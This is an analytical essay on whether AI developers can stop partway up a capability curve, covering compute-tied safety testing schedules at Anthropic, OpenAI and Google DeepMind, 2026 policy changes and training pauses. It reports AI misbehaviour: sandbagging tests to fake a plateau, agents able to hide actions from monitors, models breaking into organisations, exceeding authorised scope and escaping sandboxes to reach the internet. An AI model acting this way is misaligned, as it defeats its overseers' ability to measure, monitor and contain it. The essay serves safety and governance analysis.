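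The speed of capability growth depends on how much capability each doubling of compute adds and how quickly compute grows. The technology determines the gain per doubling, while the developer controls the growth in compute and can reduce it to zero. If capability grows fast only because compute is growing fast, the developer can stop at any level. If each doubling brings an enormous gain, even a little more training makes the system much more capable. A truly discontinuous jump happens within a single training step, so the developer can't stop partway through it.

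Take again the company that goes from 10²⁴ training operations to 10²⁷ and gains 30 points. If its chips perform 10²⁶ operations a day, the run takes ten days, but it passes 10²⁵ operations after 2.4 hours and 10²⁶ after a day. The company can save a copy of the model at each point, test it, and continue only if the results are acceptable. If a skill is absent until the fifth day and complete one training step later, the company can stop on the fourth day or the sixth, but it can't produce a model that has only part of the skill.

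Tunability, the ability to produce models at every intermediate level of capability, is therefore what lets a developer stop partway up a steep curve. Growth can be continuous in calendar time without tunability. A model already on sale may become steadily more capable as its users find better ways to prompt it and connect it to better tools, and this growth would continue even if its developer halted all training. Conversely, a company that could make a model at any level but trains only one every two years will seem to progress in jumps.

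New designs are harder to handle. A developer can train one on a small scale first and save copies during training, but it has no earlier results from that design to show which tests to run or how often to run them. As Kulveit reads them, Soares and Yudkowsky think the main disagreement is about jumps between designs, rather than within the training of one model. Kulveit doubts that this difference matters much.

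### Tests at fixed multiples of compute

Three AI companies built this reasoning into their early safety policies. Each planned to test for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and tied the tests to effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation.

Anthropic (2023) committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It recognised that it might overshoot a threshold, because companies train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take time. It therefore aimed for its tests to trip when a model had a sixth of the dangerous amount of effective compute. A model that narrowly avoided tripping one test could then have four times as much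 effective compute by the next and still have only two-thirds of the dangerous amount. If a test tripped before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training first and then work out whether the test had been too cautious.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. It graded risks as low, medium, high or critical instead of setting a numerical buffer, and allowed further development of a model only if safeguards kept the risk at high or below. It also called for tests after any major algorithmic breakthrough, and one of its example scenarios illustrates why this might matter. In that scenario, OpenAI's staff discover a much better way of prompting, and a revised forecast puts the hacking risk at critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. A rule that counted only training computation would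 have missed the change.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The laboratory aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The tests would give a warning before a model came within a factor of six of the danger level. Because the interval between tests was as large as this buffer, a model that narrowly passed one test could reach the danger level by the next, unless the tests gave warning earlier than required. A critical post, *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, notes that the laboratory did not commit to this schedule.

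| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4 times | 2 times | 6 times |
| Other occasions for a test | Every 3 months | Major algorithmic breakthroughs | Every 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Buffer below the danger level | 6 times | No figure | At least 6 times |

A schedule tied to compute adjusts to the speed of growth. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would quadruple in a little over seven months, so Anthropic's three-month rule would usually apply first. If it grew tenfold a month, it would quadruple in 18 days. The compute schedule would require the same number of tests between two levels in both cases.

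These schedules assume that no model goes from passing a test as harmless to being dangerous before the next test. The best-known examples of sudden abilities don't contradict this, because the models in those studies were far apart in scale. GPT-3 became good at three-digit addition somewhere between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, so its schedule would have put two or three tests in that gap. The PaLM model that succeeded on Word in Context used ten times as much computation as the next smaller one. Google's and Anthropic's schedules would each have added one test between them, and OpenAI's would have added three. It is unknown whether a model at any of those intermediate points would have shown any sign of the skill.

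In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, included on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but noted that it might need quantitative predictions in future. It had also completed one round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. If time horizons double every four months, they grow almost threefold in six months.

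By 2026 the companies were relying less on fixed multiples. In February, Anthropic rewrote its policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports on its deployed models. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps both. OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two, high and critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, accepts that the lower levels may have had no practical effect but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous a model was. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a policy that still specifies dangerous capability levels, with a mitigation approach for each, and now also covers misalignment.

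Tests have also become harder to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In April it clarified that one version of the threshold is met when AI doubles the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities compared with 2018 to 2024. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, but it used a more recent baseline and credited AI with only part of the gain, so the estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed that version of the threshold.

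### Whether developers would know when to stop

A misaligned AI that wanted to fake a plateau near human level could do badly on tests on purpose, but it couldn't fake the amount of computation used to train it. It would also struggle to fake its loss, because training continually adjusts a model to predict the next word better. If a model's test scores levelled off while its loss kept falling with computation along the usual trend, its developers would have reason to be suspicious. This check is weaker in reinforcement learning, which has no equally regular trend to compare with, and test scores can also level off without any deception.

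If capabilities grow continuously, systems that hide their abilities badly should appear before systems that hide them well. Developers will catch one of the earlier systems only if they test often enough. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for training models to do well on dangerous tasks, partly because a model trained to be harmless may refuse a task it could do. The company also expected that testers of much stronger models would have to consider whether the model could undermine the test.

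Monitoring can fail even with current systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses inside OpenAI. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

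Lessons from a weak system may also fail on a strong one, particularly if the strong one behaves differently because it could get away with misbehaving. If capabilities grow continuously, developers can check part of this by developing a remedy on one model, then trying it on models with four and then sixteen times the effective compute. These tests will reveal a remedy that weakens gradually, but one that fails only when the AI could escape will seem to work until then. Halting training doesn't remove this problem, and could hide it if developers used the time to adjust a model until it passed its tests without learning why it had failed them.

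### Whether developers do stop

Even if developers know when to stop, they may lose ground to competitors by doing so. Kulveit suggested two reasons a pause might still be possible. AI might frighten people, by becoming good at manipulating them or in some other way, before it reached general human ability. And if more limited AI services already brought large economic benefits, companies would have less to gain from racing to AGI. He also thought most developers would want to be able to stop a training run, whatever their aims.

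Several companies paused training in 2026. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers OpenAI's September pause, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) covers Anthropic's delay in November.

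| Company and date | What it stopped | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use for its most capable models | A model's limited access to the internet through a configuration error | 11 days |
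| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next flagship model | No incident | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's pauses came after real systems misbehaved in ways that did limited damage, which is roughly how Kulveit hoped intermediate systems would help. The company also used its current models to prepare for stronger ones. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI moved its training and testing offline and had its strongest models try to break out. According to The Tribune, the models found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October. OpenAI found no route the models could trivially have used without its monitors noticing. The repairs made the models easier to contain without making them less inclined to escape.

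The pauses were short. If capability doubles every four months, 11 days is less than a tenth of the doubling time, and six weeks is about a third. None of the pauses was close to the six months the remedy takes in the worked example.

In September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Withholding a model from the public does not by itself halt capability growth, because the company still has the model and may use it. Both OpenAI's July attack and its September incident involved models in internal testing or training.

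Anthropic's delay comes closest to Kulveit's idea of halting before the next level. A company commits the computation for a larger model during initial training, so delaying that stage postpones the next level. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The delay was still in force in early December.

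Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and Amodei admits it will make up for part of the lost time. The next training run may also start from better algorithms. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every year, six weeks of research would add about 8 per cent to the effective compute of a run of fixed size. A two-year halt would quadruple it, and a fourfold increase in effective compute was the full interval Anthropic originally set between tests. A company resuming after a long halt would need to start with a smaller run to avoid the kind of gap it had stopped to prevent.

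Anthropic did all this without being obliged to. Its 2023 policy committed it to pausing whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safety measures. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause when the policy didn't require it, and it used that freedom at least once, in the November delay. But a company is least likely to pause voluntarily when its competitors are closest, which may be when a pause matters most.

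Staff at leading AI companies made a similar point in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the industry. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the signatories when the statement launched. The list has since grown to 1,171 and includes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

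A company that pauses alone has only as much time as its lead over its nearest rival. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't copy American work so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, so the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause. On that estimate, American companies acting together might manage a six-month halt, but one company acting alone might have a much shorter lead over its American rivals.

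Amodei now wants a law, because he thinks voluntary measures won't bind everyone. UA.News reports that he would require companies to assess risks before each training run, and would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. thezvi, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure for pacing the industry. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and roughly measures how many possible next words a model's prediction is spread across. Loss would be a convenient basis for a speed limit because it falls so regularly, but a company could stay within the limit and still be surprised by a dangerous skill.

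The objection that a climb of a year or two is too short for hard safety problems assumes that nobody can pause it. If developers can stop, the time available for safety work depends on how long they can stay stopped. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and believes that companies can build it safely. The halts of 2026 have provided a few weeks of the many years that Lifland thinks are needed.
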